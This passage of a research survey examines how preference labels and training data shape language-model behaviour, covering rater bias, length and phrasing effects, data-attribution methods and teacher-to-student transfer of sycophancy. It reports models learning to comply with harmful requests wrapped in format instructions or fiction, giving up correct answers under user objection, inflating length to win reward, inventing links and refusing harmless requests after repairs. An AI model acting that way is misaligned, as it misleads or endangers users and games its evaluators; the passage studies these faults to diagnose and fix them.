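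Wang and colleagues, however, point out that a dataset can't be more accurate than its judge. They report that GPT-4 scores 86% on RewardBench, an older reward-model test, and that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. People may also be better at rating stories or personal advice, which can't be checked with a search. Reward-model tests mostly use pairs with a known right answer, so they would not measure much of that advantage.

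Liu and colleagues use both people and language models as raters. People verify a small set of pairs, which the team uses to test a reward model trained on separate, model-labelled pairs. Software then finds unverified pairs similar to the ones the reward model got wrong, and language models label these after being given human-labelled examples. Providing the examples added 0.9 points compared with model labelling without them. After eight rounds, the team extended the method to 26 million pairs with no further human work.

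The team also took pairs it had discarded, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and added them back. This raised the score of its best 8-billion-parameter reward model from 85.8 to 88.6. Many labels in public preference data are probably wrong.

### Whose preferences the labels record

HelpSteer3's raters came from 77 countries and regions, but their distribution was very uneven. For general questions, 57% were in the United States, 17% in Britain and 11% in Canada. The programming raters were more spread out, with 25% in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. In the multilingual part, no country had more than 13% of the raters.

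Cleaning the labels can narrow the range of opinion further. Suppose three of five raters prefer a blunt answer, and the other two prefer a polite one because bluntness is rude where they live. The procedure keeps the three judgments that agree and drops the other two, so the pair enters the training data as a unanimous preference for bluntness. Dropping the two judgments makes sense if those raters were careless, but no one can tell from the votes alone whether they were.

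Raters also had to skip unsafe requests and requests for medical, legal or financial advice. People's values differ a lot on these questions, so the data contains fewer of the value judgments that human raters are supposed to contribute than its size suggests.

Employers and guidelines can also affect the rankings. Scale AI managed the raters for the three English parts, who mostly judged one answer clearly better. The company Translated managed the multilingual raters, who mostly judged the answers to be tied or nearly tied. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their raters differently, though easier prompts could also explain the difference.

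The raters' guidelines for code included comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the code pairs picked the working program in 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs, compared with 66.7% for one trained only on the science pairs.

Using a model judge doesn't avoid the problem, because the judge learned its preferences from people its developer selected. Developers of closed models publish little about those people, whereas HelpSteer3 at least reports who its raters were. To find out how much the raters' location mattered, researchers would need people in different countries to rate the same pairs.

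### What audits of the labels found

Length is the best-known bias in preference labels, but it can be small. In the HH-RLHF dataset, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that chosen texts averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and that their lengths overlapped heavily. Positive sentiment and polite wording had almost no correlation with being chosen.

The lengths appear to include the earlier conversation, which is the same for both answers in a pair. If so, this shared text accounts for some of the overlap, and the 16-character difference comes entirely from the final replies. That difference is 1.7% of 956 characters, but it would be over 6% of a 250-character reply.

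In HelpSteer3, the preferred answers were longer by 9% for general questions, 11% for science, 19% for code and 4% in the multilingual part. They also had more headings, bold text and list items. These averages alone don't prove a bias, because a longer answer may be preferred for containing more useful information.

In October 2026, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues tried to address that problem in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. They audited phrases that set one thing against another, such as "rather than" and "not X but Y", which many readers now associate with text written by language models. "Rather than" was about seven times as frequent in language-processing papers from 2026 as in those from 2019.

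To see whether raters reward such phrases, the researchers fitted a conditional logistic model to four preference datasets. For two answers to the same prompt, it has the form

$$P(\text{answer 1 is chosen})=\sigma\big(b\,(d_1-d_2)+c\,(\log \ell_1-\log \ell_2)\big)$$

where $d$ is 1 if an answer contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't, and $\ell$ is the answer's length. The comparison stays within each prompt, so a phrase can't look popular just because it suits certain questions. The second term absorbs the effect of length. What remains is $b$, usually reported as the odds ratio $e^b$. An odds ratio of 1 means the phrase makes no difference. At 1.37, an answer with the phrase beats an equally long one without it 58% of the time.

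| Dataset (raters) | rather than | instead of | not X but Y | X, not Y | not only X but Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (people) | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.41 |
| HelpSteer3 (people) | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.14 |

Human raters favoured "rather than" more than the model judges did, and GPT-4 showed no preference either way. Both model judges ranked "not X but Y" and "instead of" lower, while HelpSteer3's raters favoured every phrase in the table. Only "not only X but Y" did well with all four groups of raters. These results give little support to the common guess that chat models learned to use such phrases from model judges.

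The analysis controls only for length. An answer that weighs alternatives may well be more careful and also contain "rather than", so raters may have been rewarding the care.

Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore also tested single sentences on four reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. They took 424 sentences containing "rather than" from research papers and made two altered versions of each, one without the contrasting clause and one that replaced it with a clause of the same length that contained no contrast. Each reward model scored all three versions as replies to a request for the next sentence of the paper.

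All four models scored the original higher than the version without the clause, by 0.83 to 2.46 points on average. Between about half and 70% of that gain came from having more words, because adding the replacement clause raised the score by that much too. The original still scored 0.26 to 1.13 points higher than the version with the replacement, which on the Bradley-Terry scale corresponds to winning about 56% to 76% of comparisons. For three of the four models, the clause raised the score more in sentences where one of the researchers had found it annoying.

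The researchers wrote only one replacement per sentence, so the test can't fully separate the effect of the contrast's form from the effect of what the clause said. The reward models also all came from one family, and they don't usually score research papers.

Instructions can encourage the same phrasing. To collect its answers, UltraFeedback gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow. The odds of an answer containing "not X but Y" were 1.34 times as high under a principle of honesty as under one of helpfulness, and the odds for "rather than" were 1.15 times as high. Because the principles were assigned at random, the instruction itself caused the difference. Telling a model to be honest may make it more likely to state a claim and then reject it.

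### How a small tilt becomes a habit

A preference that barely shows in one comparison can have a large effect after training. In the ideal result of preference training, the odds of a trait grow by its odds ratio raised to the power $1/\beta$. Suppose a model uses "rather than" in 5% of its answers and trains with $\beta=0.1$ on labels that favour the phrase and are otherwise neutral:

- With Tülu 3's odds ratio of 1.09, its share rises to 11%.
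- With HelpSteer3's 1.24, it rises to 31%.
- With HelpSteer2's 1.37, it rises to 55%.

Real training stops well before this point, but it moves the model in the same direction. The penalty for drifting from the reference model is weak enough that a rater's slight but consistent preference can outweigh it.

HelpSteer3 shows a preference for length passing from the rankings to the reward model. In its English parts, the preferred answers were 9% to 19% longer than the rejected ones. A reward model trained on those parts picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, 59.8% when the wrong one was wordy, and 54.9% when the wrong one was also formatted with headings and lists. In the multilingual part, the preferred answers were 4% longer, and the reward model trained on it scored 84.7%, 78.3% and 76.7% in the same three cases.

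Wang and colleagues then used each reward model, and an older NVIDIA one for comparison, to train Llama 3.3 70B with reinforcement learning. The table shows the results on Arena Hard, in which a model judge scores answers to 500 difficult user prompts.

| Reward model | Judged score | Characters per answer | Headings per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.4 | 3,020 | 0.6 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 69.8 | 2,946 | 1.3 |
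| Older NVIDIA model | 80.7 | 3,558 | 2.5 |
| HelpSteer3, English | 87.0 | 10,203 | 9.0 |

When the chat model was trained with the English reward model, its answers became more than three times as long, although no part of the reward model's training data had a length difference above 19%. The chat model writes new answers during reinforcement learning and can keep lengthening them while the score rises. Answers in HelpSteer3 averaged about 1,700 characters, so the reward model was soon scoring text far longer than most of what its raters had read.

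In one example, a user asks for a folk tune in a text-based music notation. The starting model writes a tune and explains it in a few paragraphs. The model trained with the English reward model adds a guide to the notation, a list of software and five tips for composers. Wang and colleagues partly defend the additions because a beginner might want them and a reader can skip them, but an expert would find them tiresome.

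There is still no evidence that preference training makes models use "rather than" more often. Zamaraeva and colleagues had the Tülu 3 8B model write papers from real titles and abstracts at three stages of its training. With abstracts from 2026, it used the phrase 0.44 times per thousand words after SFT, 0.22 after DPO and 0.21 at the end of training, so preference training did not increase its use. This was a weak test, because Tülu 3's preference labels favored the phrase only slightly. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol used it about two times per thousand words, but its preference data is not public.

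Developers have several ways to reduce the bias toward long responses, each applied at a different stage. The length-normalised DPO loss corrects for the number of tokens in a response but not for raters' preference for long answers.

Pairing responses of similar length reduces length bias in the labels themselves. The Olmo 3 team limited the difference to 100 tokens, which makes length a poor guide to which answer won. The pairs in the multilingual part of HelpSteer3 happened to be nearly matched in length, and training with them left answers about as long as before. Matching on length alone leaves other clues in place, though. In the same multilingual data, preferred answers had over three times as many headings as the others.

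Careful labelling also helps. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is longer or better formatted, an older Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters was right only 42% of the time, which is below chance. The best 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million curated pairs was right 86.5% of the time. The smallest model trained on the same pairs reached only 54.8%, so the model also has to be capable enough to learn from good data.

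Correcting one feature of a model's writing at a time may make a similar feature more common. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers based on 2019 abstracts, "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 uses per thousand words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. This happened during editing and not during training, but a model penalised for one phrase could plausibly learn to use a similar one instead.

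### Win rates and user votes as measures

The judges that score finished models can prefer the same kinds of answers as the raters who labelled the training data. On Arena Hard, the model with the longest answers also scored highest. Wang and colleagues did not separately test these models for knowledge or safety, so it is unclear how much of the 25-point gain was real improvement. The older NVIDIA reward model gained 18 points with answers only 18% longer, which suggests length was not the main source of every gain.

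Ivison and colleagues found a case where a win rate and other tests disagreed. They trained the same chat model with each of two 70-billion-parameter reward models, one based on UltraFeedback and the other on a mixture of datasets.

| Reward model's data | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GSM8K (mathematics) | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 26.7 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| Mixture | 31.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

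A developer who chose by win rate would pick the model that was worse at mathematics and slightly worse overall. Similarly, Olmo 3.1 Instruct's win rate rose after DPO while its safety score fell. The most extreme case is the copy of Llama 3 trained on LIMA's examples, whose answers a judge favored even though most were wrong.

Length-controlled win rates adjust for the effect of response length on a judge's choices, but not for the effects of headings, bold text or a confident tone. The method fits a statistical model to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one factor, and then estimates what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. The audit of phrasing uses the same idea. The correction changes the score but leaves the chat model as wordy as before.

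Tests of reward models have similar flaws. Liu and colleagues compared 31 reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve scores on newer tests. One reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that the correct answers in RewardBench's mathematics pairs put the result in a box and the wrong ones put it under a heading, so a reward model could pick the correct answer by recognising the layout. GPT-4 also labelled the correct answer for some chat prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels.

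User votes avoid some of these problems. On Arena, people bring their own questions, and they often know better than a contractor or a model what they wanted from the answer. The questions also change as people find new uses for chat models, while a fixed set of 805 prompts becomes outdated.

Votes alone make a poor training target, however. Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 on two sets of Arena votes, from 2023 and 2024. Both sets raised the score for following instructions from 44 to about 51. But the safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes, which also lowered the programming score from 45.1 to 37.7. The researchers suggest that Arena's voters tend to prefer more toxic answers. Some users may have voted for whichever answer did what they asked. The training method also contributed, since PPO on the 2023 votes lowered safety only to 79.4.

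A voter on Arena also doesn't have to check anything or give a reason, so a vote is similar to the unaided ratings in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which barely improved a reward model. Votes are good evidence of which answer people like when they read it, but a developer needs tests with known answers to measure whether the answer is true. The average length of the answers is also worth reporting next to any win rate.

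## Tracing the behaviour of released models to training examples

An audit of preference labels can show that raters favoured a habit, but not that a released model learned it from those labels. To show that, researchers have to start from the model's behaviour and work back to the data. Fully open releases let them test the checkpoints from before and after a training stage, search that stage's published examples for ones that might have taught the new behaviour, change or remove those examples, and run the stage again.

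Comparing checkpoints shows the training stage at which a behaviour appeared, and searching the data finds examples that may have caused it. Only retraining without those examples shows whether they did, because an alarming example may have had no effect while thousands of ordinary-looking ones caused the behaviour. An open-weight release rarely allows more than comparing the base model with the finished one. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) quotes a researcher who worked with its Olmo models as saying that the team "didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect.

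### From a change in behaviour to the pairs behind it

Researchers often test tracing methods on data they have tampered with themselves. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that they do this because a test needs a known answer, and nobody knows which examples in real training data caused a given behaviour. In February 2026, Xiao and Aranguri instead traced a fault that had arisen by accident in OLMo 2 7B. They describe the work in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from Goodfire, a company that builds tools for examining the inside of neural networks.

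During preference training (DPO), OLMo 2 began to comply with some harmful requests that included an instruction about format. Both before and after DPO, the model refused a plain request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When "(no more than 50 words)" was added to the request, the SFT checkpoint still refused every time, but the DPO checkpoint complied in 95 of 100 attempts. The same change appeared across 120 prompts of this form from real users, and it was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

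To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri had a model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 on which only the DPO checkpoint, and only with a format instruction, gave a harmful answer. They then fed the answers from both checkpoints to the SFT model and recorded its activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it reads a text. Writing $h(x,y)$ for the average activations on answer $y$ to prompt $x$, they computed two kinds of vector:

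$$b=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\big[h(x_i,y_i^{\text{DPO}})-h(x_i,y_i^{\text{SFT}})\big],\qquad d_j=h(x_j,y_{c,j})-h(x_j,y_{r,j})$$

The vector $b$, which they call the probe, represents how the model's answers changed. The vector $d_j$ represents how the chosen answer differs from the rejected one in training pair $j$. The score of a pair is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s_j=\frac{b\cdot d_j}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

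A score near 1 means that the difference between a pair's two answers points in the direction the model moved, and a score near −1 means that it points in the opposite direction. As a check, the researchers added $b$ to the SFT model's activations as it generated text. The model began to comply with harmful requests, but only when they came with a format instruction, so the probe had captured the specific fault.

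Real scores ranged from 0.59 to −0.63. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with an offensive request, often one with detailed instructions about tone and format, and the rejected answer refused. One such request was for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer refused and the rejected answer complied. In one, the chosen answer refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The dataset was therefore inconsistent about refusals, and some of the refusals marked as chosen were unnecessary.

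The way Ai2 made the pairs probably explains this. GPT-4o graded answers from 20 models in much the same way as for Tülu 3, where a quarter of the grade was for following instructions. An insult of exactly the requested length would likely score higher on that part of the grade than a refusal, which follows none of the instructions.

Xiao and Aranguri then removed the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 pairs and ran DPO again from the SFT checkpoint. Harmful answers to the 120 user prompts fell by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, but slightly lowered the GSM8K score. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Because the researchers retrained the model, these results show that the pairs helped cause the harmful answers, though not that every one of the 30,000 did.

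The researchers compared the probe with two other ways of ranking pairs. One used GPT-5-mini to score how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one. The other, a gradient-based method, looked for pairs that would change the model's parameters as training on harmful answers would. Both worked better than the probe when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000. Running the probe over the whole dataset cost about $30, not counting the cost of building it, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for GPT-5-mini.

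Dropping every pair that contained an answer from any of four suspect models gave the largest reduction, 84%. But each ranking method picked a different set of four, and the 84% comes from the most successful set, so it is weak evidence against those particular models.

The probe also works only for faults that somebody already knows about. To look for unknown ones, Xiao and Aranguri compared random user prompts with random training pairs and grouped those with similar vectors. One group again contained harmful requests that the model had started to answer. But in many of the matching pairs the chosen answer was a refusal, so those pairs should have taught the model to refuse. Ranking by similarity will find a pair that best matches any behaviour and one that most opposes it, but it doesn't explain why the model learned that behaviour rather than the opposite.

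### Forecasting the effects of DPO before training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a second Goodfire team (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) used only the data to predict which behaviours a set of preference pairs would strengthen, before anyone trained a model on them. Goodfire calls this predictive data debugging.

The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large stock. Bhalla and colleagues trained one with about 65,000 features, of which some 128 are active on an average token. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as religious discussion or the wording of a refusal. The team applied it to a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on the Olmo 3 demonstrations, and to the roughly 260,000 Dolci preference pairs made for Olmo 3 Instruct:

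1. Run the SFT model over both answers in every pair and record which features are active in each.
2. Group features that tend to be active together, which gave 814 groups, and have a language model describe them.
3. Group the pairs into 512 topics by the features in their answers, ignoring which answer was chosen.
4. For each topic and feature group, measure how much more the features appear in chosen answers than in rejected ones, compared with the rest of the dataset.
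5. Keep the differences that point the same way in both halves of the data, and rank them by size.

In step 4, each pair $i$ gets a score for each feature group $R_m$:

$$u_{i,m}=\frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g\in R_m}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_{i,g}>0.01]-\mathbf{1}[r_{i,g}>0.01]\Big)$$

Here $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are the shares of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers on which feature $g$ is active, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a group has ten refusal features, and the chosen answer activates one and the rejected answer seven. The pair scores −0.6. If such scores average −0.3 for pairs about crime fiction and −0.05 for other pairs, the difference is −0.25, and the forecast is that DPO will reduce refusals more in crime fiction than elsewhere. Subtracting the average for other pairs removes effects common to the whole dataset, such as chosen answers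 being longer.

The reasoning is the same as in DPO theory, where a trait should spread if it is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. Goodfire has published a viewer for browsing the Dolci pairs by topic and feature group.

To check the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO and compared its answers with those of the SFT model. The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation between feature groups in how much they changed ($R^2=0.9$), probably largely because of broad habits of formatting and tone, which appear throughout the dataset. A second version of the method starts from kinds of prompt and looks for narrower effects. Its forecasts accounted for 58%, which is unsurprising, since many of these kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data. The prompts in both tests also came from Dolci, so the figures are weaker evidence of how the model will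 respond to requests unlike its training data.

The team also deliberately planted traits in the model. They added the word "goblin" to about 5% of the demonstrations and 5% of the preference pairs, after which the model mentioned goblins in about half its answers to benchmark questions. The other planted traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and a reluctance to take sides. The team then tried four fixes during DPO, including deleting the offending words and adjusting the loss. Most of the fixes greatly reduced the traits, but deleting words worked less well for diffuse traits such as formality, which no single word conveys.

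In these repairs, the researchers knew what they had planted and built a detector for each trait from separate examples. The test is therefore better evidence that the method can suppress a known trait than that it can discover an unknown one. Planted traits may also be unusually easy to detect. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that generating the training data for one planted behaviour differently made that behaviour consistently harder to find inside the model.

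### Harmful compliance after DPO on Dolci and Tülu 3

One prediction was that training on Dolci would make models comply with unsafe requests. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on three models trained on Dolci's pairs and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on Tülu 3's pairs. DPO raised all four models' general scores but also made them give more harmful answers.

The preference pairs responsible often put a harmful request inside a story. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes one in which the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and find a dealer for a certain substance. The chosen answer plays along and the rejected one refuses. Before DPO, a model refused to explain an illegal gun modification for a supposed thriller novel, but afterwards it tried to help.

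The team tried two main repairs. Both start from a refusal score for each answer, which measures how far the SFT model's activations on that answer point in the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. One repair removes the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer has the largest lead in refusal score over the chosen one. The other, reward shaping, keeps every pair and adds a term to the DPO loss:

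$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta+\lambda(s_c-s_r)\big)$$

Here $\beta\,\Delta_\theta$ is the usual difference between the two implicit scores, $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\lambda$ is a negative number. If only the rejected answer refuses, the added term is positive, so the loss is already low and the model learns little from the pair. If only the chosen answer refuses, the term is negative, and the model learns more from the pair than it would without the term.

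The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on a set of safety tests and the average accuracy on 17 tests, mostly of reasoning and mathematics.

| Model and measure | SFT | DPO | DPO without 5% of pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | 40.4 | 43.4 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, harmful answers | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
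| Olmo 3 7B, accuracy | 54.1 | 62.9 | 63.3 | 64.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, harmful answers | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, accuracy | 58.8 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Tülu 3 70B, harmful answers | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Tülu 3 70B, accuracy | 50.7 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 63.1 |

Removing one pair in twenty brought harmful answers back to the SFT level or below it, and lowered accuracy by at most a point. This is good evidence that a small part of the data caused the loss of safety and that the gains in accuracy came from the rest. The figures for the two smaller models come from the best of several settings, so a developer who repeated the work might get slightly worse results. The rise in harmful answers for Olmo 3 7B was small, and the Olmo team's safety tests had shown a slight improvement after DPO.

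The repair that Goodfire presents as an improvement in both safety and performance also made the models answer fewer harmless requests, which measures of accuracy and harmful answers don't capture. DPO had made the models more compliant in general, raising the share they answered of a set of harmless requests from 88–90% after SFT to 98–100%. Removing pairs kept most of that gain, with 93% to 98% answered. With reward shaping, three of the four models answered fewer harmless requests than they had before DPO, and Olmo 3 7B answered only 80%. For a developer who cares about over-refusal, removing pairs looks like the better choice, even though it leaves more harmful answers.

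### Shifts that nobody would have tested for

Some of the forecasts concerned behaviour that developers are unlikely to test for. One group of Dolci pairs contains requests for fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and the smell kills the fish. The chosen responses are detailed versions of the scene, and the rejected ones are polite refusals. After DPO, the model responded to such requests more enthusiastically. One of the five highest-ranked OLMo 2 pairs in Xiao and Aranguri's work is very similar, so the prompts may have been carried over from one dataset to the next.

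The team also correctly predicted that three other behaviours would increase after DPO: made-up web links in answers about sensitive topics, recall of which benchmark a description refers to, and flattery of people who ask muddled physics questions. The table shows how three of the four behaviours changed when the team removed the matching pairs and retrained the model. The team tested each behaviour with 100 prompts. A model judge scored the fan fiction for features of the genre.

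| Behaviour | SFT | DPO | DPO without matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction (average score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Made-up links (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Benchmarks correctly named | 8% | 25% | 28% |

Here the forecasts were right about the behaviour, but the matching pairs were not its main cause. For the fan fiction, Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT demonstrations. The model had already learned to write such stories from these, and the researchers suggest that other preference pairs, perhaps ones that reward related kinds of writing, made it more likely to do so. Without the retraining, anyone who looked at the pairs in the fish group would have concluded that those pairs caused the behaviour.

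Habits that occur together are also hard to separate. In another experiment, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B against one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text, emoji or tables. Most of these repairs also reduced the other habits, which suggests that the model treats them partly as a single style. This can help a developer who wants plainer answers, but not one who wants to reduce other formatting while keeping tables.

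### Values and judgments across checkpoints

In July 2026 another group used the same checkpoints to measure which values Olmo 3 7B Instruct expressed at five points in training, from the base model to the end of reinforcement learning. About 44,000 questions each forced the model to choose between two of 265 values without naming either. A judge model decided which value each answer favoured, and a Bradley-Terry model turned these results into a ranking of the values.

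The ranking of values changed most during the SFT stage for direct answers and during DPO, and less during the earlier SFT on reasoning. Reinforcement learning changed it least, and not by much, perhaps because that stage rewarded only answers that could be checked. SFT raised safety values, such as suiting an answer to the user's age, and DPO lowered them again. This agrees with the results on harmful compliance but is only partly independent of them, because the top-scoring answer for many safety values was a refusal, so the ranking partly measured how often the model refused. When the group rewrote the questions to avoid refusals, the changes still followed a line from more to less cautious, though less closely.

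The group then trained Olmo on other data to see what changed the ranking. Training on 16,000 of Olmo's own preference pairs changed its values more when the group swapped the labels than when it kept them. Pushing the SFT model further towards caution seems to have been easier than undoing what it had learned.

Training on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF made Olmo less safe, even though the chosen answers are safer than the rejected ones. Many of the chosen answers were still much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. A method that looks only at the difference between the two answers would have wrongly predicted that the training would make Olmo safer.

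Both of Goodfire's methods also assume that what researchers can read from a model's activations matters for what it writes. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that a model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect. Laubrock gave six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions German texts and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts.

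On average, post-training made these answers worse. In the two models with a checkpoint for each stage, the change came during SFT, and swapping layers between checkpoints traced it to the early layers. Post-training improved answers on another task, judging whether statements containing a negation were true. Every model's activations distinguished the true statements from the false ones, but several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected this. In both tasks, post-training mostly changed how the model used information it already had. That fits the idea that a model learns most of what it knows in base training, although the change in the early layers affected more than style.

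To test for a cause, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On chat messages, its answers flipped, and it now tended to mistake human messages for AI ones. The differences that distinguish AI writing from human writing in news seem to be reversed in chat.

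## Traits passed on by the models that write the responses

Goodfire traced harmful compliance in Olmo models to training pairs whose chosen answer did what a harmful request asked, so the cause was visible in the data. A model could also pick up a habit from the models that wrote its training answers, even if none of those answers shows it. Neither a developer reading the data nor a filter for bad examples would then find the problem.

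### Giving way to an objection

The best-documented case is sycophantic agreement, which means giving up a correct answer because the user objects to it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured it in two-turn conversations. The model first answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU. The user then objects in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." None of the objections proposes another answer. The study used 1,000 questions that all 49 of its models had answered correctly, so any changed answer was wrong. A model's sycophancy rate is the share of answers it changed, averaged over the 11 objections.

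For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the rate was 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after reinforcement learning. DPO raised the rate for 10 of the 11 objections, but the DPO model's rate varied with the wording, from 0% for some objections to 92% for others. When the researchers tried six objections that named a particular wrong option, the model gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. So the model accepted nearly any wrong answer a user proposed even before DPO, and DPO made it more likely to drop its own answer when the user objected without proposing another.

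Most of the rise came from Dolci's size-based pairs (Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B). Training on those alone gave a rate of 38%, and training on the judged pairs alone gave 21%.

Tülu 3 8B, which is built on a Llama base model, is a second case. Training on its original preference pairs, all judged, lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. Blank and colleagues kept those prompts, had the two Qwen3 models write new answers, and ran DPO again from the same SFT checkpoint. The rate rose to 27%. Because the prompts were the same, the difference must come from which models wrote the answers, how the pairs were labelled, or both.

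### How the teachers' rates relate to the student's

To find out which property of the writers mattered, the group measured the rates of nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. It then trained 15 new copies of the Olmo 3 SFT model. For each copy, one teacher wrote all the chosen answers and another from the same family wrote all the rejected ones. If $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the two teachers' rates, the predictor was

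$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

The group derives this from DPO's implicit score. When one teacher writes every chosen answer and another every rejected one, the score that best explains the labels is the log of the ratio of the two teachers' probabilities for an answer. The group approximates this ratio with the ratio of the rates at which the teachers gave way. Qwen3-32B gave way 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%, so their log ratio is about 3.1. Across the students, the log ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the rate ($R^2=0.76$). The table shows nine of the pairings, with rates in per cent. The starting rate was 12.5%.

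| Chosen teacher (its rate) | Rejected teacher (its rate) | Log ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6) | 3.1 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 32B (13.6) | Qwen3 4B (6.7) | 0.7 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2) | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1) | 0.5 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7) | Qwen3 14B (5.3) | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3) | Qwen3 4B (6.7) | −0.2 | 24.5 |
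| OLMo 2 32B (27.1) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4) | −0.5 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9) | −0.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6) | Qwen3 32B (13.6) | −3.1 | 0.6 |

The first and last rows use the same two teachers with the labels reversed. Blank and colleagues give the rate in the first row as 35% in their main text and 38.1% in their detailed results. Either way, the student gave in far more often than Qwen3-32B, the teacher whose responses it was learning to prefer. With the labels reversed, the student's rate fell to 0.6%, well below its rate before training.

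Sycophancy may not be the only thing that passed from teacher to student, though. Within most families the larger model gave way more often, so teachers that differed widely in sycophancy usually differed widely in size too. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' parameter counts fits the same students' rates about as well as the sycophancy ratio does ($R^2$ of roughly 0.8).

Two model families help separate the explanations. In OLMo 2, the smaller model gave way more often, and the student's rate was higher when the smaller model wrote the chosen answers, as the sycophancy account predicts. But although Qwen3 14B gave way slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, choosing the 14B model's answers over the 4B model's still doubled the student's rate.

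Part of the effect may come from how the weakest teacher behaves in conversation. Qwen3 0.6B almost never changed its answer after a plain objection, yet it switched 59% of the time when the user named a wrong option. After plain objections, then, it may simply have been repeating its last answer, not holding to what it knew. A student trained to write less like it could learn to take more notice of objections, which this test counts as sycophancy. The student with reversed labels also became worse in general. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 56% to 39%, partly because its answers became so wordy that they hit the length limit before naming an option.

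The comparison of training methods supports the idea that the contrast between teachers causes the increase. The group trained the SFT model on Dolci with six other methods that, like DPO, learn from better and worse answers: KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO. All six gave rates between 32% and 45%. Further SFT on the chosen answers alone gave a rate of 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. The highest figures are less reliable, because the APO version that scored 45% often failed to name any option in its second answer.

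### Looking for the pairs responsible

Blank and colleagues first looked for preference pairs that displayed the habit, because developers could delete those pairs if a few thousand of them had taught it. Only 4% of Dolci's preference pairs have more than one turn, and a keyword search followed by a check with a model found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In those, the user usually asks for something the earlier reply left out, and both answers comply.

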